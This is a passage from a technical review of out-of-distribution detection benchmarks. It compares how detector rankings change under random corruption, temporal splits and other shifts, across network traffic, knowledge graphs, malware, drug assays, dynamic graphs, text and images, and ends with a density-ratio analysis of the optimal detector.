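| BERT | Hidden features that are hard to predict from the others | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| OC-SVM | Position outside a boundary around the training data | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| deepSVDD | Distance from the centre of the training data | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
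| SO-GAAL | Similarity to artificial outliers | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The ranking of the methods depends on which years the test data come from. LOF is best on data from the training years, BERT on the next three years, and COPOD on the last two, although its score there is no better than chance. SO-GAAL stays close to chance in all three periods.

Most of the FAR scores are well below 0.5, which is more informative than a score near chance. Reversing the autoencoder's scores, for example, would raise its AUROC from 0.20 to 0.80, because it tends to give normal traffic higher anomaly scores than attacks. Dragoi and colleagues measured the distance between the splits and found that normal traffic in FAR lies far from the training data, while attacks in FAR lie quite close to the old normal traffic. One cause they point to is the rise in DNS requests, from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.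 This benchmark penalizes high anomaly scores on unfamiliar normal traffic, but a benchmark that counted such traffic as OOD would reward them.

The abrupt change in 2014 also makes it hard to interpret the IID, NEAR and FAR scores as a steady decline. BERT's AUROC was about 0.22 for 2014 and 0.37 for 2015, so the more distant year was easier. The decline between IID and NEAR depends partly on how the data were prepared. The main results use binned values for three of the features, including bytes sent. With the raw values, the isolation forest scores 0.94 on IID, 0.95 on NEAR and 0.33 on FAR, and the autoencoder scores 0.90, 0.87 and 0.31. The one-class detector OC-SVM still falls from 0.82 on IID to 0.71 on NEAR. The evidence for a collapse in 2014 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a gradual decline before it.

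Updating the model each year helped a little. Dragoi and colleagues trained a new BERT model for each year, using both the new data and the previous year's model, which the new one learned to imitate. This raised the AUROC by about 3 points on average over ordinary training on all the years together, but the scores for 2014 and 2015 stayed below chance.

### Entities that appear after the cutoff

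Network records have no named entities, so they cannot show what happens when a new person or organisation enters the data. In *Inductive Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Emerging Entities*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in four graphs of dated news events. Three come from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which records political events, and the fourth is GDELT, which also covers economic and cultural events. They used the first half of each graph for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 30% for testing.

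In the forecasting task, a model takes a date and an incomplete event, such as (Varoufakis, visits, ?), and ranks all entities as possible answers. Zhao and colleagues call an entity emerging when it first appears in an event, and they test the models on queries from that moment. The metric is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. The best possible score is 1, and a model that always ranked the correct answer tenth would score 0.1.

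| Graph | Entities | Emerging entities | Best earlier method, MRR | TransFIR, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 7,128 | 1,301 (18%) | 0.135 | 0.169 |
| ICEWS18 | 23,033 | 3,434 (15%) | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 10,488 | 1,954 (19%) | 0.192 | 0.220 |
| GDELT | 7,691 | 1,020 (13%) | 0.073 | 0.110 |

The percentages follow from the paper's counts, but its text puts the share of entities absent from training at roughly 25% and doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, such entities are common but a minority. All the models compared did markedly worse on events with an emerging entity than on the whole test set. TransFIR, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, did best on all four graphs, though its scores are still low.

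To find out why the models fail, Zhao and colleagues examined the embeddings of LogCL, the strongest earlier method on two of the graphs. Every entity starts with a random vector, including those that first appear after training. During training, the vectors of known entities move to a region of their own, while those of emerging entities contract into a dense cloud. The researchers measured the contraction with a collapse ratio. For a set of vectors with d dimensions and covariance matrix Σ, the spread is

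spread = (det Σ)^(1/(2d))

The spread of a cloud of entities is the geometric mean of the standard deviations along its main axes. The collapse ratio is the spread of the emerging entities divided by the spread of a reference set, such as the known entities. For example, in two dimensions, emerging entities with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 have a spread of √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. If the known entities have standard deviations of 2 and 2, their spread is 2, and the ratio is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. On ICEWS14, LogCL's ratio fell from 1.02 before training to 0.0055 after it, so the emerging entities' spread ended up at about 1/180 of the reference set's.

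Zhao and colleagues blame the lack of past events to learn from. The training method may also contribute, because such models typically learn by treating every entity except the correct one as a wrong answer. An entity that has not yet appeared is therefore always counted as wrong, and training pushes all such entities in similar directions.

TransFIR avoids the collapse by giving each entity a fixed vector that a language model computes from its name, and using patterns from similar entities. For "Presidential Candidate (Mexico)", it correctly predicted a statement directed at the Mexican government, because other officials had made such statements to their governments. It failed on Bala Ngilari, whom a Nigerian judge investigated, because the name did not indicate what kind of entity it referred to.

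Even a short history of an entity helps. Every method Zhao and colleagues tested did better on entities absent from training if they had appeared earlier in the test period than if they were appearing for the first time. Whether an entity counts as new therefore depends on both the training cutoff and the data the system can access at query time.

The study measured forecasting, which is a different problem from detection. A program can recognise an unseen entity by checking a list of training entities, without using the model. A benchmark whose OOD items mostly involve unseen entities would therefore be nearly as easy as one made of absurd triples, even if every item were real. Rare entities, novel contexts and changed facts make a harder test because the model has a trained vector for every entity involved.

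### Malware and drug candidates

In malware detection, researchers began splitting data by time after finding that random splits overstated their models' performance. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) evaluated three published detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. They argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 were inflated. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

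Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They compared Drebin, a linear classifier, with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives F1 scores when the training and test sets both contain about 10% malware.

| Test design | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
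| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All test apps newer than the training apps | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Malicious apps come in families of close variants. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, so the detector has already been trained on variants of most test items. In real use, new families appear that were not in the training data. In the third design, a classifier can also learn to tell the periods apart, for example by which Android functions existed at the time, and use this instead of signs of malice.

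To summarise performance over time, Kan and colleagues compute F1 for each month and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. If F1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months, the area is the average of 0.7 and 0.5, which is 0.6. Over the 48 months from 2015 to 2018, Drebin scored 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Calculated in the same way, Drebin's precision was 0.75 and its recall 0.39, so its errors were mostly from labelling new malware as harmless, which an OOD detector is supposed to catch.

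Drug discovery offers a more direct test of uncertainty. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) used measurements from 15 assays at AstraZeneca, laboratory tests that each measure one property of a chemical compound. Each assay covered between 5,082 and 92,161 compounds. Seven assays belonged to particular projects and measured whether a compound acts on a chosen target in the body. The other eight served many projects and measured general properties such as solubility and toxicity.

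The researchers sorted each assay's results by date and split them into five roughly equal parts. They trained on the first one, two or three parts, used the next part for validation and tested on the one after that. This gave three tests per assay, or 45 in all. Each model predicted the probability that a compound had the desired property.

The evaluation compares the models' probabilities with the laboratory results and uses no ID or OOD labels, so it is an example of the error rule. One metric sorts the predictions into ten equal groups and compares each group's average predicted probability with its actual share of successes. If a model predicts 80% on average for a group and 60% succeed, that group's error is 0.2.

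Project assays shifted more than general ones, both in the chemistry of the compounds and in the share with the desired property. Friesacher and colleagues suggest this is because a project tries one series of related compounds after another. One would expect ensembles to be most useful for project assays, where more of the compounds are unfamiliar. The table shows how often an ensemble of 25 networks and a single network were among the best methods by calibration error. Both can be among the best in the same test, because several methods were often statistically indistinguishable.

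| Assays | Typical shift | Ensemble among the best | Single network among the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project assays | Larger | 13 of 21 tests | 11 of 21 tests |
| General assays | Smaller | 13 of 24 tests | 5 of 24 tests |

The ensemble's advantage was smallest where the shift was largest. Friesacher and colleagues suspect the changing share of successes is responsible. Disagreement among networks can reveal an unfamiliar compound, but it does little to show that familiar-looking compounds now succeed less often. The two groups of assays also differ in size and purpose, so the shift may not fully explain the difference.

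Recalibrating the ensemble on the validation data had a similar weakness. It worked less well the more the validation compounds differed from the test compounds. When the models trained on three parts, it improved the probabilities in 8 of the 15 assays.

### What a time split costs

Researchers can redraw a random corruption many times, but they have only one record of a given decade of traffic. BERT's AUROC on the FAR split varied by about 0.0006 between training runs. This variation reflects the randomness of training and does not show how BERT would have performed if DNS traffic had not jumped in 2014. The millions of records from the split's two years amount to roughly one observation of a large change. The 15 assays are better in this respect because each has its own history, although all come from one company.

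Labels also take time to obtain. The date rule can be applied immediately, but the error rule can't be applied until a laboratory has measured the compound or an editor has entered the fact in the graph. Kan and colleagues count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flag it and as harmless if none do, and leave out the rest, about 9% of the apps in their source. If antivirus programs are slow to recognise a new family, a test set built soon after the cutoff would label some of that family's apps harmless. These labelling errors would affect the newest items, which matter most to the test.

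Results also depend on the cutoff date and the length of the test period after it. Zhao and colleagues varied the test period from 10% to 70% of the timeline on two of their graphs. Scores generally fell as the test period grew, although some of the older methods improved slightly at 70%. A longer test period includes more emerging entities but also leaves less training data, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

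The ranking of methods can change as well. The two malware detectors, both trained on apps from 2014, had these F1 scores over time, by the area measure:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The neural network is ahead only in 2016. The original *TESSERACT* study found deep learning more robust to time over a shorter test period, but Kan and colleagues report that this advantage does not hold consistently over the longer one. The drug-discovery rankings were no more stable. Friesacher and colleagues also scored the methods with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and only 7 of the 15 assays had a method among the best at all three cutoffs.

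## Does the ranking of methods depend on the kind of shift?

Lee (2025), in the knowledge-graph preprint *Decomposing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, reported that the ranking of methods reverses between random corruption and temporal shift, but later marked those results as unreproduced. Studies of other data address the broad claim that rankings depend on the kind of shift in the test, and the narrower claim that rankings under random corruption are wrong for temporal shift. Most of the evidence concerns the broad claim and has little to do with time.

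Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Predicting links in changing networks

A dynamic graph is a network whose links carry dates, such as a record of flights between airports. In dynamic link prediction, a model receives two nodes and a date and estimates whether a link exists between them at that time. The test uses real links from the last part of the record and false links, called negatives. To make a negative, a program usually keeps the date and the first node of a real link and draws the second node at random. This is the same as replacing the tail of a triple.

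Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, argued that such negatives are too easy. Most random pairs of airports have never had a flight between them, whereas a useful model should predict whether a regular flight will be missing this week. They compared three kinds of negatives:

- Random negatives join the first node of a real link to a random second node.
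- Historical negatives are links from the training period that are absent on the date in question.
- Inductive negatives are links that first appeared during the test period and are absent on the date in question.

They also introduced EdgeBank, a program that involves no learning. It stores past links and predicts a link if that link is already stored. One version stores every past link, and the other stores only those from a recent window. EdgeBank resembles support look-up, except that it stores whole pairs of nodes.

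A short formula shows how much its score depends on the negatives. Suppose EdgeBank remembers a share p of the real test links and a share q of the negatives. Because it gives only two different scores, its AUROC is

½ + (p − q)/2

If the program has stored 80% of the real links and none of the random negatives, its AUROC is 0.90. If all the negatives are historical and the program keeps every link it has seen, it has stored every negative (q = 1), and its AUROC falls to 0.40 on the same real links.

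Poursafaei and colleagues tested five learned methods and both versions of EdgeBank on 13 networks, including e-mails, flights, food trade and votes at the United Nations. The table shows each method's average AUROC over the networks, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | Random negatives | Historical negatives | Inductive negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.91 (1) | 0.67 (4) | 0.67 (3) |
| TGN | 0.85 (2) | 0.75 (1) | 0.73 (1) |
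| JODIE | 0.84 (3) | 0.65 (5) | 0.63 (5) |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.76 (4) | 0.74 (2) | 0.48 (6) |
| DyRep | 0.75 (5) | 0.69 (3) | 0.67 (2) |
| EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.74 (6) | 0.45 (7) | 0.47 (7) |
| TGAT | 0.72 (7) | 0.63 (6) | 0.65 (4) |

(One of TGN's scores with random negatives, 0.80 on the flight network, looks like a misprint for 0.98. Correcting it would raise TGN's average to 0.87 but leave it second.)

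CAWN, a neural model that learns from walks along past links, was best or tied for best on 10 of the 13 networks with random negatives, but on only 5 with historical ones. On the food-trade network, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.60, while the windowed EdgeBank's rose from 0.67 to 0.81. Someone choosing between these two by their scores on random negatives would have picked the one that was worse at predicting which trade links would lapse. The overall ranking changed a good deal but did not reverse, and TGN was near the top in all three tests.

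Some of these figures are uncertain. CAWN's results with historical negatives varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 on one network. Another network had so few inductive negatives that random ones made up 85% of the inductive test. CAWN's performance also correlated most closely with that of the unlimited EdgeBank, and it lost the most on the harder negatives, which suggests that it relies on memory. This pattern comes from only five learned methods.

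The real test links come from the same later period in all three tests, so the experiment varies the corruption and holds time fixed. On this later data, random corruption can give a different ranking from more realistic negatives. However, the task is to tell real links from false ones, and a later link doesn't count as OOD. Every node appears in the training data, so the tests contain no unseen entities.

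*New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) compared TGN, EdgeBank and preferential attachment, a rule that favours nodes with many existing links. On one dataset, each method ranked first under a different choice of negatives. TGN led with historical links, at an AUROC of 0.825, EdgeBank led with inductive links, at 0.758, and preferential attachment led with a variant called inductive destinations in the study, at 0.951.

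### When most of the links are new

Huang, Poursafaei and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs*, replaced the single negative for each real link with a ranking task. The model ranks the true second node against many false ones, normally a mixture of historical and random negatives, and the metric is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Their results for two networks differ sharply:

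| Method | Wikipedia edits, MRR | Amazon reviews, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | 0.749 (1) | 0.341 (4) |
| CAWN | 0.711 (2) | 0.193 (6=) |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.571 (3) | 0.025 (8) |
| EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.495 (4) | 0.023 (9) |
| TGN | 0.396 (5) | 0.349 (3) |
| TCL | 0.207 (6) | 0.193 (6=) |
| TGAT | 0.141 (7) | 0.355 (2) |
| GraphMixer | 0.118 (8) | 0.521 (1) |
| DyRep | 0.050 (9) | 0.220 (5) |

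GraphMixer moved from eighth place to first, while both versions of EdgeBank fell to the bottom. One explanation Huang and colleagues offer is the difference in surprise index, the share of test links that never occurred in training. It is 11% for the Wikipedia network and 99% for the Amazon network. Wikipedia editors return to the same pages, but people rarely review the same product twice, so remembering old pairs is almost useless on the Amazon network.

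The surprise index can't be the whole explanation. In the benchmark's flight network, only 2% of test links are new, yet the windowed EdgeBank scored 0.387 against TGN's 0.705. On cryptocurrency transfers, with a higher index of 12%, the two were nearly equal at 0.580 and 0.586. The Wikipedia and Amazon tests also have differences besides novelty. The Wikipedia record covers a month and the Amazon record about two decades. The Wikipedia test used every possible false page, while the Amazon test used 100 false products for each real one.

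Later work has kept the harder negatives. *TGB 2.0* (2024), which extends the benchmark to knowledge graphs with dates, reports that choosing random negatives without regard to the relation makes the MRR too high. This matches the results from type constraints on knowledge graphs without dates. *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* (2026) still reports results for random, historical and inductive negatives separately.

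The meaning of "inductive" varies between papers, so readers need to check it in each one. Poursafaei and colleagues use it for new links between known nodes. *Base3* (2025) describes inductive negatives as ones that include entities absent from training. *Dynamic Graph World Modelling* warns that testing with inductive negatives is not the same as testing on new nodes.

### Corrupted graphs and later papers

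Wu and colleagues come closest to testing the narrow claim directly, because they scored the same OOD detectors on random corruption and on data from later years. The detectors work alongside a graph neural network, which classifies each node using the node's features and those of its neighbours.

In the temporal test, the nodes are research papers from arXiv, an online archive, and the links are citations. The test follows the date rule, with papers from before 2015 as ID and papers from 2018 to 2020 as OOD. The corruption tests use three smaller networks, including Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers. The original network is ID, and structure manipulation ("random links" in the table) or feature interpolation ("mixed features") produces the OOD data. Another test uses Twitch, a video-streaming site, with users in one regional network as ID and users in three others as OOD.

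The table shows AUROCs and ranks for the six detectors that have scores on every test and train without OOD data.

| Detector | Cora, random links | Cora, mixed features | Later papers | Other Twitch regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 0.88 (1) | 0.93 (1) | 0.71 (1) | 0.67 (2) |
| Energy | 0.72 (2) | 0.86 (2) | 0.64 (2) | 0.51 (3) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.71 (3) | 0.85 (3) | 0.64 (3) | 0.34 (6) |
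| GKDE | 0.69 (4) | 0.83 (4) | 0.58 (4) | 0.48 (4) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 (6) | 0.50 (5) | 0.57 (5) | 0.47 (5) |
| ODIN | 0.50 (5) | 0.50 (6) | 0.54 (6) | 0.67 (1) |

(The last two columns average the scores for individual years and regions. The paper's own Twitch averages for ODIN, GKDE and Mahalanobis distance do not match its regional scores. They would put GNNSafe first and ODIN second, but the maximum softmax probability would still be last.)

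The six detectors rank in the same order on later papers as on mixed features. The order for random links differs only in the last two places, where the scores on Cora are no better than chance. The top three are also the same on the other two corrupted networks, of Amazon products and of co-authors. A developer who chose a detector by its scores on random corruption would therefore have picked the best of the six for later papers.

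GNNSafe's AUROC rose from 0.66 on 2018 papers to 0.78 on 2020 papers, so papers from more distant years were easier to detect. The top three detectors were the same in each year.

The Twitch results show that a real shift can change the rankings, since maximum softmax probability falls to last place and ODIN rises to first. However, this shift is between regions rather than over time.

Wu and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a universal reversal, but they cover a narrow range of detectors. The top three all use the outputs of the same kind of classifier. GNNSafe, the method Wu and colleagues propose, gives each node an energy score, which tends to be lower for familiar nodes. It then twice averages each node's score with the mean of its neighbours' scores. A node with an energy of −2 whose neighbours average −6 moves to −4 in the first step. None of the six detectors is support-based,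 so a swap in rank between score-based and support-based detectors could not have appeared in these tests.

Outlier Exposure, which trains on sample outliers, helped more on the two real shifts (the temporal test and Twitch) than on the corrupted networks, a hint that the choice of test can matter. For the temporal test, its sample outliers were papers from 2015 and 2016, between the ID and OOD periods, and it scored 6 points above the maximum softmax probability on later papers. On Twitch, with sample outliers from a further region, it gained about 19 points. On the two corrupted Cora tests, it scored 3 to 4 points below the maximum softmax probability. It gained 1 to 3 points on the other corrupted networks, but the maximum softmax probability already scored above 0.95 there, which left little room for improvement.

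Tests of newer graph detectors, such as EviSEC, still rely heavily on synthetic data. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modifies GNNSafe to prevent extreme scores from spreading between neighbours. Its main result is a 28.4% reduction in FPR@95 on randomly generated links, which alone gives little evidence of how the method performs on later data.

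### Two families of text detectors

Text provides the clearest example of two families of detectors swapping ranks. Arora, Huang and He compared detectors on 14 pairs of datasets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They distinguished semantic shift from background shift, which is roughly covariate shift for text. Density methods performed better under background shift, while calibration methods (their term for confidence detectors) performed better under semantic shift.

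Density methods would therefore do better than calibration methods on a benchmark that pairs film reviews with book reviews, and worse on one that adds new types of customer request. They would lose their advantage on the first benchmark if it counted the book reviews as in-distribution.

The study varied the kind of shift and not time, but its result has a consequence for later data, which usually contain both kinds. For a fixed set of ID items, the AUROC on a mixture of OOD items is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, because each comparison involves only one OOD item. Take two imaginary detectors:

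| OOD items in the test | Density detector | Confidence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Background shift only | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Semantic shift only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 80% background, 20% semantic | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 20% background, 80% semantic | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Two later periods could therefore produce opposite rankings even though both tests are realistic. For example, a newspaper archive might change mainly in style in one decade and mainly in subject in another, so a single temporal split cannot show which family is better for temporal shift in general.

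The result dates from 2021, before today's large language models. These models encode much more information about both styles and subjects, so the size of the difference between the two families may have changed.

### Images: the dataset matters too

OpenOOD v1.5 shows that rankings can change even when the kind of shift stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested 19 detectors that can be added to an already trained classifier on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using images of new classes as the OOD items in both benchmarks. For near-OOD items, the nearest-neighbour detector KNN ranked first on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.91) but 15th on ImageNet (0.71). ASH, which alters the network's internal activations before scoring, went from 16th to first. The benchmarks differ in the size and variety of their images, the number of classes and the classifier network.

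A comparison that changes both the dataset and the kind of shift can't by itself show which one changed the rankings. If KNN had won on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and lost on later photographs of ImageNet classes, the passage of time might not be the cause, because a change of dataset alone can produce a swap of that size.

Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results avoid this problem because they use the same classifier and ID images for near-OOD and far-OOD items. ASH ranked first on both. ViM, which combines the network's outputs with its internal features, rose from 14th on near-OOD items to third on far-OOD items, while the maximum softmax probability fell from seventh to 15th. The kind of OOD item therefore affects the ranking, though not necessarily which method comes first.

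*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* provides the most recent image evidence, from tests of nine detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One of its benchmarks, ImageNet-X, splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes and separates close relatives. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. Because all the images come from the same collection, detectors can rely less on differences in style.

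The table ranks the nine detectors by AUROC on five of the tests. The conventional test uses OOD images from unrelated collections.

| Detector | Conventional | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| CLIPN-A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| LoCoOp | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| EOE | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| NegPrompt | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| CoOp | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
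| GL-MCM | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| MCM | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| IDPrompt | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

NegLabel ranked first on the conventional test but eighth on ImageNet-X. This may be partly because the conventional test no longer separates the detectors well, with all nine AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95.

On ImageNet-FS-X, by contrast, the ranking of detectors stayed almost the same. This benchmark uses the same division into classes but adds drawings, corrupted photographs and other altered images to both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. Every detector lost between 4 and 7 points, but the rank correlation was 0.90. A change in appearance that affects both sets equally makes the task harder without favouring particular detectors.

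The two remaining tests use shifts that arise in practice. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Its OOD images show unfamiliar species, and both the in-distribution and OOD images come from new camera locations. NegPrompt dropped from first place to last on this test. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, and its change in appearance comes from the year each image was taken. It is the only one of these tests that involves time, but the AUROCs lie between 0.51 and 0.56, so the ranking mostly compares detectors that failed. The OOD images also show unfamiliar types of building or land use, whatever their date, so a detector gets no credit for recognising that an image is recent.

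In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) graded the amount of shift instead of dividing images into a few groups. They used CLIP to represent each image with one set of numbers for its content and another for its appearance. For each set, they measured the distance from every test image to the nearest ImageNet image. They used these distances to sort the test images into eight levels of semantic shift (content) and eight of covariate shift (appearance).

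Among eight detectors, KNN gained 6.6 AUROC points per level of semantic shift and the maximum softmax probability gained 5.6, but GradNorm gained only 1.3 and RankFeat 0.8. Over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest, the gap between KNN and GradNorm would shift by about 38 points in KNN's favour. A test maker can therefore favour one of these two detectors over the other by choosing how unusual the OOD items are.

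Covariate shift had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. On ordinary photographs, greater covariate shift lowered the AUROC of seven of the eight detectors, but on computer-generated images with more drastic changes of style, such as paper cut-outs, it raised the AUROC of many of them. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes make the content harder to recognise, while extreme ones look like a new kind of content. This is consistent with *ImageNet-OOD*, where every detector examined reacts to corrupted photographs. These results also mean that more severe corruption can raise or lower a detector's score.

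### How strong is the evidence?

The rank correlations below, calculated from the published scores, put the comparisons on a common scale.

| Comparison | What differs | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and historical negatives | Type of false link | 7 | 0.57 |
| Random and inductive negatives | Type of false link | 7 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia edits and Amazon reviews | Network, share of new links | 9 | −0.45 |
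| Mixed features on Cora and later papers | Network, corruption or time | 6 | 1.00 |
| Random links on Cora and later papers | Network, corruption or time | 6 | 0.94 |
| Later papers and other Twitch regions | Network, time or region | 6 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, near-OOD | Dataset and classifier | 19 | 0.28 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet | Similarity of OOD items | 19 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X | Added changes in appearance | 9 | 0.90 |
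| ImageNet-X and iWildCam | Dataset, camera location | 9 | −0.43 |

These figures are imprecise because they are based on few methods. Two unrelated rankings of nine methods would have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty, so −0.43 is not good evidence of even a partial reversal. Many of the methods are also variants of one another, and their ranks tend to change together.

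The evidence that rankings change is still strong. They change for links, texts and images, and they change even when researchers keep the ID data fixed and alter only the items that a method should reject. The text study found a consistent difference between two families of methods, which is more informative than a reshuffling of individual methods. But adding the same changes in appearance to both the ID data and the items to reject barely altered the order on ImageNet-X. Most of these results date from 2021 to 2024, though rankings also vary between tests in the 2025 image benchmark, which covers a different set of detectors.

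The evidence for the narrow claim is much weaker. The link-prediction results support part of it, since tests with random negatives did not correctly predict which methods would cope with realistic negatives from the same later period. AnoShift, the network-traffic benchmark, shows that the best method can change from one period to another, but it includes no test with random corruption. Among these studies, only Wu and colleagues compare the same detectors on random corruption and on OOD data defined by date, and the two rankings are almost the same. Their comparison of six detectors does not rule out a reversal between score-based and support-based methods, but it shows that the best detector on random corruption can also be the best on later data.

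## Why would a method win on one test and lose on the other?

Different detectors can win on two tests that use the same ID data, because the best possible detector also depends on the OOD data. An experimenter who knows both distributions can use an exact rule to find it.

### The best detector for a given test

Let p_ID(x) be the probability of item x under the ID distribution, and p_OOD(x) its probability under the OOD distribution. (For continuous measurements, these are probability densities.) The best detector ranks items by the density ratio

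Λ(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no detector catches more OOD items at the same false alarm rate than one that ranks items by the ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). Flagging x adds p_OOD(x) to the detection rate and p_ID(x) to the false alarm rate, so the detector should flag the items with the highest ratio first. Since this ranking is optimal at every false alarm rate, it also has the highest AUROC.

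*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which each item is a single number. The ID numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD numbers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags large numbers. If the OOD curve in a second test is centred on −2, the ratio becomes e^(−2x − 2), and the best detector flags small numbers. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on both tests.

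| Detector | OOD centred on 2 | OOD centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags large numbers | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Flags small numbers | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Flags numbers far from 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The ID data are the same in both columns, yet the best detector for one test is the worst for the other. The detector in the last row uses only p_ID and flags whatever is improbable under it. It is not the best on either test but does reasonably well on both.

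### Why confidence is ideal for random tails

In a random corruption test on a knowledge graph, the density ratio has a simple form. Let q(h, r) be the probability that a test triple has head h and relation r, and let p(t | h, r) be the probability that a recorded triple with this head and relation has tail t. The graph has N entities. A corrupted triple keeps its head and relation and receives each entity as its tail with probability 1/N, so

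p_ID(h, r, t) = q(h, r) × p(t | h, r)

p_OOD(h, r, t) = q(h, r) × 1/N

Λ(h, r, t) = 1 / (N × p(t | h, r))

(This ignores the usual step of redrawing tails that produce a recorded triple, which affects few draws.) N is the same for every triple, so the best detector flags the triples with the lowest p(t | h, r). Suppose N is 10,000 and the query is (Warsaw, capital of, ?). If Poland has a probability of 0.9, France 0.0005 and physics 0.000001, their ratios, 1/(N × p(t | h, r)), are about 0.0001, 0.2 and 100.

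Estimating p(t | h, r) is also the task of a link predictor, a model that predicts the tail t from h and r. A good link predictor's score is therefore the ideal detector for this test. Training on random negatives gives an equivalent detector. If a model is trained with the usual logistic loss on equal numbers of recorded triples and copies with random tails, the score that minimises the loss is log(N × p(t | h, r)), which equals −log Λ.

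Detection requires scores that are comparable between queries. Adding 10 to every score for "capital of" would not change which country the model ranks first for Warsaw, but many false statements about capitals would then score higher than true statements about other relations, and the AUROC would fall. A model can therefore rank correct answers highly and still be poor at detection.

Confidence also loses its special status if the corruption recipe changes. If the program draws tail t with probability g(t) instead of 1/N, the ratio becomes g(t) / p(t | h, r). Suppose the program draws tails by how common they are in the graph, and the query asks for a politician's citizenship:

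| Tail | p(t given h, r) | g(t) | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| San Marino | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The model gives France higher confidence, but France is the more suspicious answer because the program inserts it so often. The best detector has to adjust the model's confidence for how popular the tail is.

### A later period has no fixed recipe

Under the date rule, which labels every later item OOD, the ratio has two factors. With "old" for the training period and "new" for the later one,

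Λ = [q_new(h, r) / q_old(h, r)] × [p_new(t | h, r) / p_old(t | h, r)]

The q factor measures how much more often this head and relation appear, and the p factor measures how much more often they appear with this tail. A confidence detector has access only to p_old, so it ranks triples by 1/p_old. The figures below are invented.

| Later fact | q_new / q_old | p_old | p_new | Λ | 1/p_old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
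| (Greece, negotiates with, Eurogroup) | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| (Angela Merkel, meets, president of Malta) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 200 |
| (Lithuania, currency, euro) | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The confidence detector correctly ranks Lithuania first but reverses the other two. It scores the meeting with Malta's president as highly suspicious, although such meetings are as common in the later period as before. Even its success with Lithuania depends on having the complete triple, because a detector that checks only the model's confidence in its own answer, "litas", does not flag the example.

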